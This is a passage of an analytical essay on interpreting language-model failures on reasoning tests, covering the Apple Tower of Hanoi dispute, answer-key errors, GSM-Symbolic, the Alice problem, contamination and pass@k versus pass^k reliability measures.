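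A separate test of counting would show how much of the failure comes from miscounting. Suppose a model solves 90% of puzzles in the ordinary alphabet and correctly names the letter two places along in the shuffled alphabet 60% of the time. If it has to count once per puzzle, it should solve about 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the shuffled puzzles. If it has to count twice, once to find the rule and once to apply it, it should solve about 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32%. A score of 10% would mean that something besides counting was going wrong.

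The wrong answers would help too. In the example, PGB suggests a miscount, because B is only one place after W in the new order. PGY suggests that the model was still using the ordinary alphabet, where Y is two places after W. Failing to use the new order at all would be much closer to what Lewis and Mitchell suspected. GPT-4's trouble with unfamiliar shift ciphers is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

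### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The most public of these disputes began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that reasoning models break down completely on larger puzzles. They used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In the river crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

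The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which newer models have since replaced. Each model answered 25 times for each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer. On small puzzles, versions of the models without extended reasoning did as well as or better than the reasoning versions. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero.

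As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. They also failed at about the same size when the prompt included the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and they only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current reasoning models might face fundamental barriers.

#### Did the models run out of room?

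To move n disks, the player must move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the other n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves,

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer, so a model will eventually run out of tokens however well it understands the puzzle.

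*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, made the token limit its main objection. An earlier version assumed that models rewrote the whole list of moves at every step. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves and reach the 64,000 limit at about seven disks, close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that the models don't do this. At 10 tokens per move, a single final list needs 10,230 tokens for 10 disks and 40,950 for 12. It exceeds the limit only at 13 disks, where it needs 81,910.

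The revised reply acknowledges that the models failed well before that point. It suggests that they chose to stop, and quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This would explain a correct but unfinished list, but not mistakes near the beginning. In an appendix responding to critics, *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that the first error usually came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with 10 disks.

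Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output limit more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reran the Tower of Hanoi and found that token limits were not the main cause of failure. The output limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, but it does invalidate results for the largest towers, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the results above 12 disks.

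#### Small errors over many moves

A model that rarely makes a mistake will still fail most long puzzles if a single mistake counts as failure. If it gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes L moves with probability p^L. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) calculate that a model with p = 0.9999 would complete the 8,191 moves of the 13-disk Tower of Hanoi only about 44% of the time. They argue that Shojaee and colleagues should have compared their results with this baseline.

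Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the probability of success. A model that follows the correct method throughout, with occasional slips at a steady rate, could therefore show a sudden collapse in accuracy as disks are added. This is a problem for Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), who in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually and treat an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching. They do so even though their paper includes the formula p^L for the Tower of Hanoi, where p is the probability of getting each move right and L is the number of moves.

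Independent slips alone don't seem to explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. It was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means 95%, the same error rate per move predicts about 66% with eight disks, but almost none of the solutions in its reasoning were correct at that size.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation in which errors build up. In their account, a model looking back over many similar tokens pays slightly too much attention to the wrong ones. These small errors add up over the length of the task, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

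accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this version with independent slips, with both set to give 95% at five disks. It is an illustration, not a fit to any model's results.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 10 per move | Success if slips are independent | Success if errors build up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 95% | 95% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 81% | 16% |
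| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 66% | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.1% | 0.02% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the models a simple rule for choosing which disk to move, based on the position of the last 1 in the move number's binary form, counted from the right. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. They also relabeled the disks at random so that a memorized solution would be useless. Accuracy fell as the formula predicts, even though the models did not have to work out a plan.

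A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many kinds of decline, so the match alone is weak evidence for the mechanism. The evidence is somewhat stronger because the formula does not fit everything, and it did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was switching methods for numbers of different lengths, and when they made it follow a single method, the formula fit. They also predicted that labeling each digit with its place would reduce stray attention. In multiplication, the labels raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy above that of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

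If this account is right, the models had a real limit in how long they could follow a method reliably, not in whether they could understand one. That limit also depends on the system around the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) states that a model that must get every step right will almost surely fail eventually, but it also describes methods that let a system built on language models complete over a million steps without an error.

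#### River crossings with no solution

The first version of Apple's paper included river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, because a boat that holds three people can't get six or more pairs across under the puzzle's rules. It counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these puzzles. They reply that the models mostly failed from three pairs up, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves.

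The reply is fair. It also shows that length can't explain every failure, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. *The Illusion of Thinking* suggests that models have seen few examples of larger river crossings because these are rare on the web. If so, the failures on them may be partly an effect of training, like those on the rare ciphers.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved them with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. These puzzles take almost no planning, because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, even though moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of crossings work. The number of moves in a solution is therefore a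 poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

Lawsen says that the original test penalized models for correctly recognizing impossible puzzles. That would be a serious flaw in the test, but a model that calls an impossible puzzle impossible may not have recognized that it is. Khan and colleagues found that o4-mini, without tools, sometimes declared solvable river crossings "logically impossible". A better test would include both five pairs crossing in a boat that holds three, which is solvable, and six pairs crossing in the same boat, which isn't. To show that it can recognize impossible puzzles, a model would have to call only the second one impossible.

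#### Should models be allowed to write code?

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did very well, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Khan and colleagues found that o4-mini could solve a river crossing with 20 pairs once it could run code. The model tested its first plan, saw that it failed and replaced it. GPT-4o had the same tool but ran a faulty plan and presented the result as a solution.

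*The Illusion of Thinking* objects that programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. It compares the test to a math exam in which students must work out an integral by hand, even though software could do it. The objection is persuasive for the Tower of Hanoi, whose program is in many textbooks, but less so for o4-mini's river crossing, where the model found and corrected a mistake in its own plan.

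In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, rejects this defense because he considers a limit on output length a bug that doesn't excuse the model's failure. He also asks why anyone would trust a system with military strategy if it can't reliably solve a puzzle as simple as the Tower of Hanoi. The limit does matter to anyone who needs a long answer, but Apple's claim was about reasoning, and a model that reasons perfectly would still reach the limit at 13 disks.

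Later models have not ended the dispute. In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles and still reported steep falls in accuracy, often of more than 50 points. Newer models have already replaced those two. Apple's title goes further than the evidence so far, which supports the narrower conclusion that the models of 2025 lost track during long or tightly constrained puzzles, including some they could solve by other means.

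### Wrong answer keys

The impossible river crossings are an extreme case of a common problem that also affected the MNLI items Madaan and colleagues examined. A September 2026 audit of six physics benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) attributed 63% of the error cases it examined to the benchmarks rather than the models.

That figure doesn't mean that 63% of the questions were faulty. Even a small number of bad questions can account for most of a strong model's apparent errors. Let k be the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key, and let a be the share that the model really gets right. If the key also marks every wrong answer as wrong, the share of apparent errors that come from the key is

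ka / (ka + 1 − a)

If 5% of a test's answer key is wrong, the share of a model's marked errors that are actually correct answers is about 5% for a model that gets half the questions right, 17% for one that gets 80% right, and 62% for one that gets 97% right. So the marked errors of a better model reveal less about it. A researcher looking for patterns in a very strong model's failures may mostly be studying mistakes in the answer key.

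Audits can be biased too. If auditors check only the answers marked wrong, they can raise a model's score but never lower it, because they will miss any question where the model's answer matches an error in the answer key.

Automatic checking can also misjudge models, because the checking program can contain errors. In the checkers puzzle, a piece may jump only over a piece of the other color. The checking program that Utsho and colleagues print requires only that the jumped square isn't empty, so it would also accept a jump over a piece of the same color. This error could make models look better than they are.

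### Telling the two apart

The easiest checks can be done before testing any model. A search program can confirm that each small puzzle has a solution, and people who didn't write the questions can try to answer them. If capable people disagree with the answer key, the question needs fixing. If they do well, as the linguists did on HANS, bad wording is less likely to explain a model's failure. The model may still fail because the test requires something that is easy for people but hard for models, such as counting through a shuffled alphabet.

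If a researcher suspects a particular auxiliary factor, the obvious experiment is to change that factor and leave everything else alone. A higher score isn't enough to settle the matter, because extra help of almost any kind can raise scores. The useful quantity is

(gain on items where the factor should matter) − (gain on items where it shouldn't)

If raising the output limit improves accuracy by 30 points on long answers and 28 points on short ones, the limit was not the main problem. The irrelevant clauses in Li and colleagues' experiment provided a similar check.

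Wrong answers can also help show whether the test or the model caused a failure. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model that runs out of room for its answer should give correct moves but stop before the puzzle is solved. A model that loses track should make an illegal move partway through, and one that has memorized a smaller puzzle might repeat that puzzle's solution. Researchers can write down these predictions before they look at the answers.

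Without such predictions, a determined defender can explain away any failure. Lawsen first attributed the failures to the amount of text needed to rewrite every move, then to the models stopping on their own, and kept the same conclusion when the first explanation turned out to be wrong. Apple's researchers also kept their conclusion after dropping the puzzles that had no solution. Either side may have been right to do so, but neither conclusion was being tested unless some result could have changed it.

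The phrase "ideal conditions" in the definition of competence makes this easier, because one can always imagine better ones. Someone could call the lack of a hint like Jo's an auxiliary factor in the car wash question, even though the question tests whether the model notices the constraint without a hint. Help makes a test fairer only if the model still needs the ability being tested to pass. One way to check is to give the same help to a system known to lack that ability. If that system also passes, the help is providing the answer.

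## How far can a conclusion drawn from failures be generalised?

Even when the test is sound and the model is at fault, a wrong answer is not enough to show that "language models can't reason". That claim requires separate evidence that the question is typical of a kind of task, that the model is typical of all models, that today's models are a guide to future ones, and that the error reflects the lack of a general ability.

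### From one question to a kind of task

Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues gave this problem, which they call "Alice in Wonderland", to dozens of models in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), using four combinations of numbers, none above seven.

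GPT-4 answered one combination correctly almost every time and another almost never, in 60 attempts at each. A researcher who had tried only one combination could have concluded either that GPT-4 had mastered such problems or that it couldn't solve them. More attempts at the same combination would only have measured the result for those numbers more precisely. GPT-4's average, about 48%, is also misleading because it suggests that GPT-4 gets each version right about half the time.

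To find out why the models failed, Nezhurina and colleagues asked easier questions about the same family. One was how many girls there are in total, which is also M + 1. Models that almost always failed the original problem did well on this one, so they could count Alice as a girl and add her to her sisters. The original differs mainly in asking for the number of sisters from the brother's position. The researchers conclude that the models failed to recognize the same structure across versions of one problem.

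The controls alone don't support a conclusion that broad, since they are also consistent with a specific difficulty in switching to the brother's position. But scores also varied greatly when the researchers replaced brothers and sisters with male and female friends, so the difficulty isn't confined to families. The researchers acknowledge that their problems are not very diverse, so the results are good evidence about questions of this form but much weaker evidence about everyday reasoning.

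### From one model to all models

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tried a wider range of problems. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems, and wrote 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. These are the results for five of their 25 models, all of which are now outdated:

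| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't do genuine logical reasoning. But changing the names and numbers in the problems hardly affected GPT-4o's score and slightly raised Llama's. Adding two conditions roughly halved Gemma's score but barely affected o1-preview's. These models have broadly similar architectures, so differences this large are evidence against classing the failures as what Song and colleagues call intrinsic to the architecture.

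Some of the smaller drops may be chance. A model that would get 85% of all such questions right will often score anywhere from 78% to 92% on a random set of 100. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse with new names and numbers, while one did significantly better. Two of these four differences are doubtful. The published table gives the base versions of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B exactly the same scores on the new questions as their instruction-tuned versions, which suggests a copying error.

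Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models. After accounting for the fact that hard original questions tend to have hard variants, they found a significant change in eight models. If there were no real effect, about one in 20 would pass the same threshold by chance, so the effect probably exists in some models. In the other 12, it may be absent or too small to detect with 100 original questions.

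The new questions also contained larger numbers. In one example that Ivanova and colleagues examined, the original total was 62, but the new totals ranged from 100 to 500. When Długosz and colleagues took the size of the numbers into account, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

Arithmetic errors explain only part of the drop, though. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B Instruct's answers and found that 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations, the model would get all four right about 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 93.4% on the new versions. That difference accounts for roughly two of the eight points Gemma lost.

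The models also responded differently when Długosz and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic. Gemma 2B's disappeared when the examples listed the known quantities and the goal under separate headings, which may have helped it keep track of what each number referred to. Llama 3 8B often left its answers blank when the examples used an unfamiliar format. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, the only explanation the researchers could find was that the models were repeating patterns from training.

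These diagnoses are tentative, as the researchers say. A drop in score can be statistically significant with one prompt and not with another, even if its size hardly changes. But if the diagnoses are even partly right, similar drops had several causes, and "language models can't reason" is a poor description of a model that mainly made arithmetic errors.

### From current models to future ones

Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5, a small model, on 10,000 questions with one extra condition. It improved slightly on questions of that kind but got worse on questions with two extra conditions. They took this as a sign that more training data would not help language models reason better, although they had trained one small model in one way. Their own results already gave a reason to doubt the conclusion, because a different kind of training had apparently worked. OpenAI had trained o1-preview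 to reason at length, and it scored 94% on the questions with two extra conditions.

Adding irrelevant statements caused the largest drops in performance, and Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drop was statistically significant for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

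*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test in March 2026 on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released its irrelevant statements, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 questions. The new statements lowered scores about as much as the originals had. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of them to be truly irrelevant. On those 117 questions, the models lost between zero and two points, which could easily be chance.

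The version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper came out also did well on the 117 questions, so the difference came from the change in the questions rather than from progress since 2024. Many of the rejected statements could reasonably affect the answer. For example, one gave a second price for the same item.

This doesn't excuse all the original errors. In another of Apple's problems, Liam buys school supplies and the question asks what he should pay now, mentioning that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, even though the question plainly asks for the current price. There is also no obvious reason to leave small kiwis out of a count of kiwis.

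If GPT-5.5 tends to be misled by the same statements as the other models, it will label those statements ambiguous, and the filtering will remove the questions that would have exposed the failure. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the statements and often disagreed with GPT-5.5. Depending on the judge, the filtering would have kept 12% or 36% of the questions, though the drop was close to zero in both cases. Human judges who had not seen the models' answers would provide a better check.

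### When researchers keep the questions that models fail

Failures that people share online are rarely a random sample. Someone tries many questions, and the one that produces a ridiculous answer gets the attention. Some researchers also select for failures on purpose, as Wu and colleagues did when they built a test by keeping the impossible requests that had made a strong model fail. Such a test is useful for studying how models fail, but not for estimating how often they fail.

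The size of the distortion is easy to work out. Let f be the probability that a model fails a particular question, which varies from question to question. If a researcher tries every question once and keeps only those the model fails, its expected failure rate on a second attempt at the kept questions is

(average of f²) / (average of f)

Suppose 90% of the questions in a test are easy and the model fails them 1% of the time, while the other 10% are hard and it fails them half the time. Its overall failure rate is 5.9%. If a researcher keeps only the questions it failed and asks them again, the failure rate is about 43%. The rate rises even though the model has not changed, because hard questions make up a tenth of the original set and most of the new one.

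Selection also distorts comparisons between models. If a researcher uses one model to choose the questions, the test will focus on that model's weaknesses, and another model with different weaknesses will look better than it should. To estimate how common a failure is, researchers have to choose the questions before they see any answers, then report the successes along with the failures.

### Why famous puzzles lose their value

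Nezhurina and colleagues published their problem about Alice in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved almost every version of it, including one in which Bob replaced Alice. But it did very badly on an unpublished version that mentioned both Alice and Bob, even though that version required much the same reasoning.

The researchers suspect that the published problem had entered Claude's training data. To test whether this could produce such a pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of that problem. Like Claude, it did well when Bob replaced Alice but poorly on the version with both. Training on a puzzle can therefore produce the pattern, but the experiment doesn't show that Anthropic trained Claude on this one, and the problem had only a month to get into the data, which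 is little time.

A puzzle becomes a weaker test of reasoning when its answer becomes widely known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model capable of the required reasoning solves a new puzzle 95% of the time and a model incapable of it solves the puzzle 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 9.5 to 1 in favor of the ability after a right answer and 18 to 1 against it after a wrong one. If the answer becomes so well known that both models give it 95% of the time, both ratios fall to 1, and neither a right nor a wrong answer is evidence about the ability.

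High scores on other well-known tests may hide the same problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 94.3% on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems, but only 0.3% on the version of the Alice problem about friends. Leaked test questions could explain this gap, but the model could also be better at competition mathematics than at keeping track of who is friends with whom.

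### The case for a real limit

The strongest claims about missing abilities go back to a debate that predates language models. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A program that works with symbols can do this almost automatically, because it builds both sentences from the same parts by the same rule. Language models are neural networks, and a neural network could in principle learn one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn challenged supporters of neural networks to explain why this never happens in human minds.

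Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, stress that meeting the challenge requires an explanation, not just good behavior. If a language had only four sentences, a network could store them in a list and handle each one perfectly, but the list would not explain why everyone who understands one of the sentences understands the other three. So no test score, however high, could meet this part of the challenge.

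Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested the behavior of a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had described in 2023 as "perfectly systematic". The network learned to translate made-up words into rows of colored dots. If "fep" means a red dot and "blicket" means "repeat three times", then "fep blicket" means three red dots. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 random phrases using the same rules that Lake and Baroni had tested, and tried each phrase with every assignment of words to colors. The network was right every time on 51 phrases, some of the time on 24 and never on 25. Because the researchers did not pick these phrases for their difficulty, the result is a fair estimate of how often the network fails on phrases of this kind.

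The pattern of the network's errors is more damaging than their number. On one phrase, the network was right 62% of the time when the color it had to use in a new way was green, but only 16% when it was yellow. It was trained on rules that produced two to eight dots, and it could learn a new word for repeating something that many times, but not for repeating it nine times or even once. Another version, trained without any rules that produced four dots, couldn't reliably repeat something four times. We would expect a person who can repeat a dot three times and five times to be able to repeat it four times.

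These results refute the claim about Lake and Baroni's network, but they are weak evidence about language models. The network was small, had a tiny vocabulary and had learned only this task. Goodale and Mascarenhas nevertheless conclude that current neural networks with generic architectures don't behave systematically, which is a large generalisation from one network. They also strongly suspect that people would do better on the new phrases, but they didn't test this.

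In 2025, Mancoridis and colleagues introduced the term "Potemkin understanding" for cases in which a language model defines a concept correctly but then misapplies it. The name comes from the story of the fake villages built to impress Catherine the Great. A model might, for example, explain a rhyme scheme correctly and then complete a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. Teachers can test students by asking for definitions because a student who can define a concept can usually use it. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a correct definition from a model is much weaker evidence that it understands.

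GPT-4o's cipher work fits this description, since it wrote out correct tables and then failed to decode with them. But when a model states a rule correctly and then fails to follow it, that doesn't by itself show that its understanding is fake. Decoding a long message takes many steps, and a mistake in any of them spoils the answer. The argument that the understanding is fake is strongest when the concept takes only one step to apply and the model also misses its mistake when it checks its own work.

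Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) makes the broadest argument of this kind. His examples include a puzzle in which six pieces have to slide into new positions on a three-by-three board. Several models made illegal diagonal moves, and GPT-4.5 called its 30-move solution "carefully reasoned and optimized". The shortest solution takes 15 moves. No solution can be shorter, because the distances the pieces must travel add up to 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 15.

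In Sotala's other examples, models asked several questions at once after he had told them to ask only one, and described a character touching an object in the pocket of a jacket she had left in a closet. He accepts that a little training would fix any of these errors. But he argues that the models had already trained on a vast number of similar tasks, and if that training didn't carry over to something so simple, it probably won't carry over to real novelty. He expected models to keep improving at benchmarks and at mathematics, programming and logic problems with checkable answers, but to produce few novel results.

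Sotala adds that if later models solve all his examples, he will not change his mind at all. He is talking about success after publication, when developers may have trained their models on those examples. Failure on a test can be evidence against an ability only if success would be evidence for it, because the probabilities of success and failure must add up to one. His position is therefore consistent as long as success on new tasks of the same kind would count as evidence for the ability.

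One of Sotala's own results also points to a narrower problem, which is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a suitable method but didn't use it without a hint. When he asked it how one might solve such puzzles in general before giving it this one, it wrote a search program and found a 15-move solution. Readers reported in the comments that newer reasoning models could solve the puzzle without the hint. Sotala had been 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture. He lowered this to 30% at most after considering how a model might learn to check its own work for contradictions.

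### Comparing models with real people

Millière and Rathkopf illustrate their objection to mechanistic chauvinism with a model that learns a general method of addition unlike the one people use. They argue that the model can add if its method works for numbers it has never seen. A model that had only memorized a huge table of sums could not add, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table.

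This is a good reply to anyone who objects that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 differently from the way children do. It doesn't defend GPT-4's performance on the Alice problem, because a method that works for one number of sisters and fails for another isn't general. GPT-4 therefore falls short by Millière and Rathkopf's own standard.

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner argues that researchers often judge machines' answers against an idealized human who is always rational, learns from a single example and knows the true reasons for every decision. He calls this bias "anthropofabulation", because it combines a human-centered standard with a made-up account of how well people meet it. Psychologists have made the same mistake with apes, in studies where children sat on a familiar adult's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers through a plastic screen.

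One of Buckner's examples is the common complaint that neural networks need far more training examples than people do. Human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 distinct images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes may get 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. Buckner suggests that tens of thousands of examples would be a fairer count than one. He was writing about image classifiers and game-playing programs, before today's language models, but the question of what to count as an example applies to language models too.

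The dispute over GSM-Symbolic shows the same bias. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it concerning that scores varied when only the names in a problem changed, and wrote that one wouldn't expect this of a grade-school student who truly understood the mathematics, but they didn't test any students. Ivanova and colleagues point out that people also miscopy numbers and make arithmetic mistakes, so we should expect some variation even from someone who reasons correctly every time. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that an ideal reasoner who understood a question would not vary at all, which may be true, but few people would meet that standard.

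In a similar test, a reader of Sotala's post tried to solve the sliding puzzle as a language model has to, in text and without drawing or copying anything. He kept losing track of the pieces and had to start over several times. He eventually found a 15-move solution but was only 80% sure it was right. This is one person's attempt, and he had the advantage of seeing the text laid out as a grid. But it suggests that some of what looked like poor reasoning was difficulty keeping track of a board in words.

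Buckner's criticism is weaker where researchers tested people instead of assuming an idealized human performance. In the riddle study, people did much better than the models on the altered riddles, and the linguists who took the HANS test made few mistakes.

### What open conjectures can and can't settle

The case for a lasting limit would be strong if models from several developers kept failing simple new problems that nobody had selected for difficulty, even with time to reason, but passed control tests that used the same basic skills. Each new generation of models would also have to solve the published problems while doing no better on new ones. The case would be weak if the failures disappeared once ambiguous questions were removed, had different causes in different models, or became rarer on new problems as quickly as on published ones.

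The evidence is mixed. Models from several developers failed the Alice problem but passed its controls, and the unpublished version revealed a weakness in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones on newer versions of the problem. o3-mini and o1-preview averaged more than 70%, and their scores varied little when the numbers in the problem changed. Nezhurina and colleagues can't rule out that these two models had trained on similar problems. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current models do.

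Mathematics now provides a much harder test of novelty. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A model can't recall the solution to an unsolved problem from its training data, so this result is very hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only repeat solutions they have seen. It also contradicts Sotala's expectation of few novel results, although he expected the most progress in fields like this one, where answers can be checked.

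Such proofs are weaker evidence of reliability. In October 2026 OpenAI posted hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch's report on the release, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, counted solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. That is an extraordinary rate for unsolved problems. But one correct proof settles a conjecture however many attempts fail, whereas someone asking for advice about an errand usually gets only one answer and has no proof to check.

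A model could therefore produce new mathematics and still get the Alice problem wrong for some numbers of sisters. These results don't show whether any model does both, because the models that solved the open problems are not the ones that failed the simple ones. Researchers would have to give the same model new problems of both kinds and report every attempt.

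## What should capability evaluations do with systematic failures?

An evaluation can test what a model can do at its best, what it does reliably, or how it does it. The same failure can matter a lot for one of these questions and hardly at all for another.

GPT-5, for example, chose "drive" in seven of Wunderlich's ten runs of the car wash question. The other three runs should worry anyone who relies on it for advice. Someone asking what it can do at its best would look at the seven, although picking at random between the two options would do at least that well about 17% of the time. To find out how GPT-5 chose, a researcher would need to measure its selectivity, which requires also asking a version of the question in which the car isn't needed.

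### Best-case and reliable performance

Evaluators often measure best-case performance by giving a model k attempts at a task and counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. This measure is called pass@k. A stricter one, pass^k, counts the task only if all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

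With four attempts, the two measures quickly move apart:

| Success on one attempt | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 70% | 99% | 24% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| 97% | over 99.99% | 89% |

A programmer with good automated tests can throw away the failed attempts, so pass@k is the more useful number. A customer who gets a single answer and can't check it needs something closer to pass^k.

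Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* tracks both measures for AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. It reports a substantial gap between the two for every model. Over 24 months of new releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly.

Rewording a question can have much the same effect as repeating it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested about 20 models on several wordings of the same questions. These are the median scores on four of its six benchmarks:

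| Benchmark | Original wording | Right on every wording | Right on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |

Of the GSM8K questions the median model failed, it answered 64% correctly in at least one other wording, so a single failure there is weak evidence that a model can't solve the problem. The median model also failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it had answered correctly, which makes a single correct answer weak evidence of reliability.

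The last column can overstate a model's ability. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses at random on five wordings of a question will get at least one right 76% of the time. GSM8K answers are numbers, which are much harder to guess.

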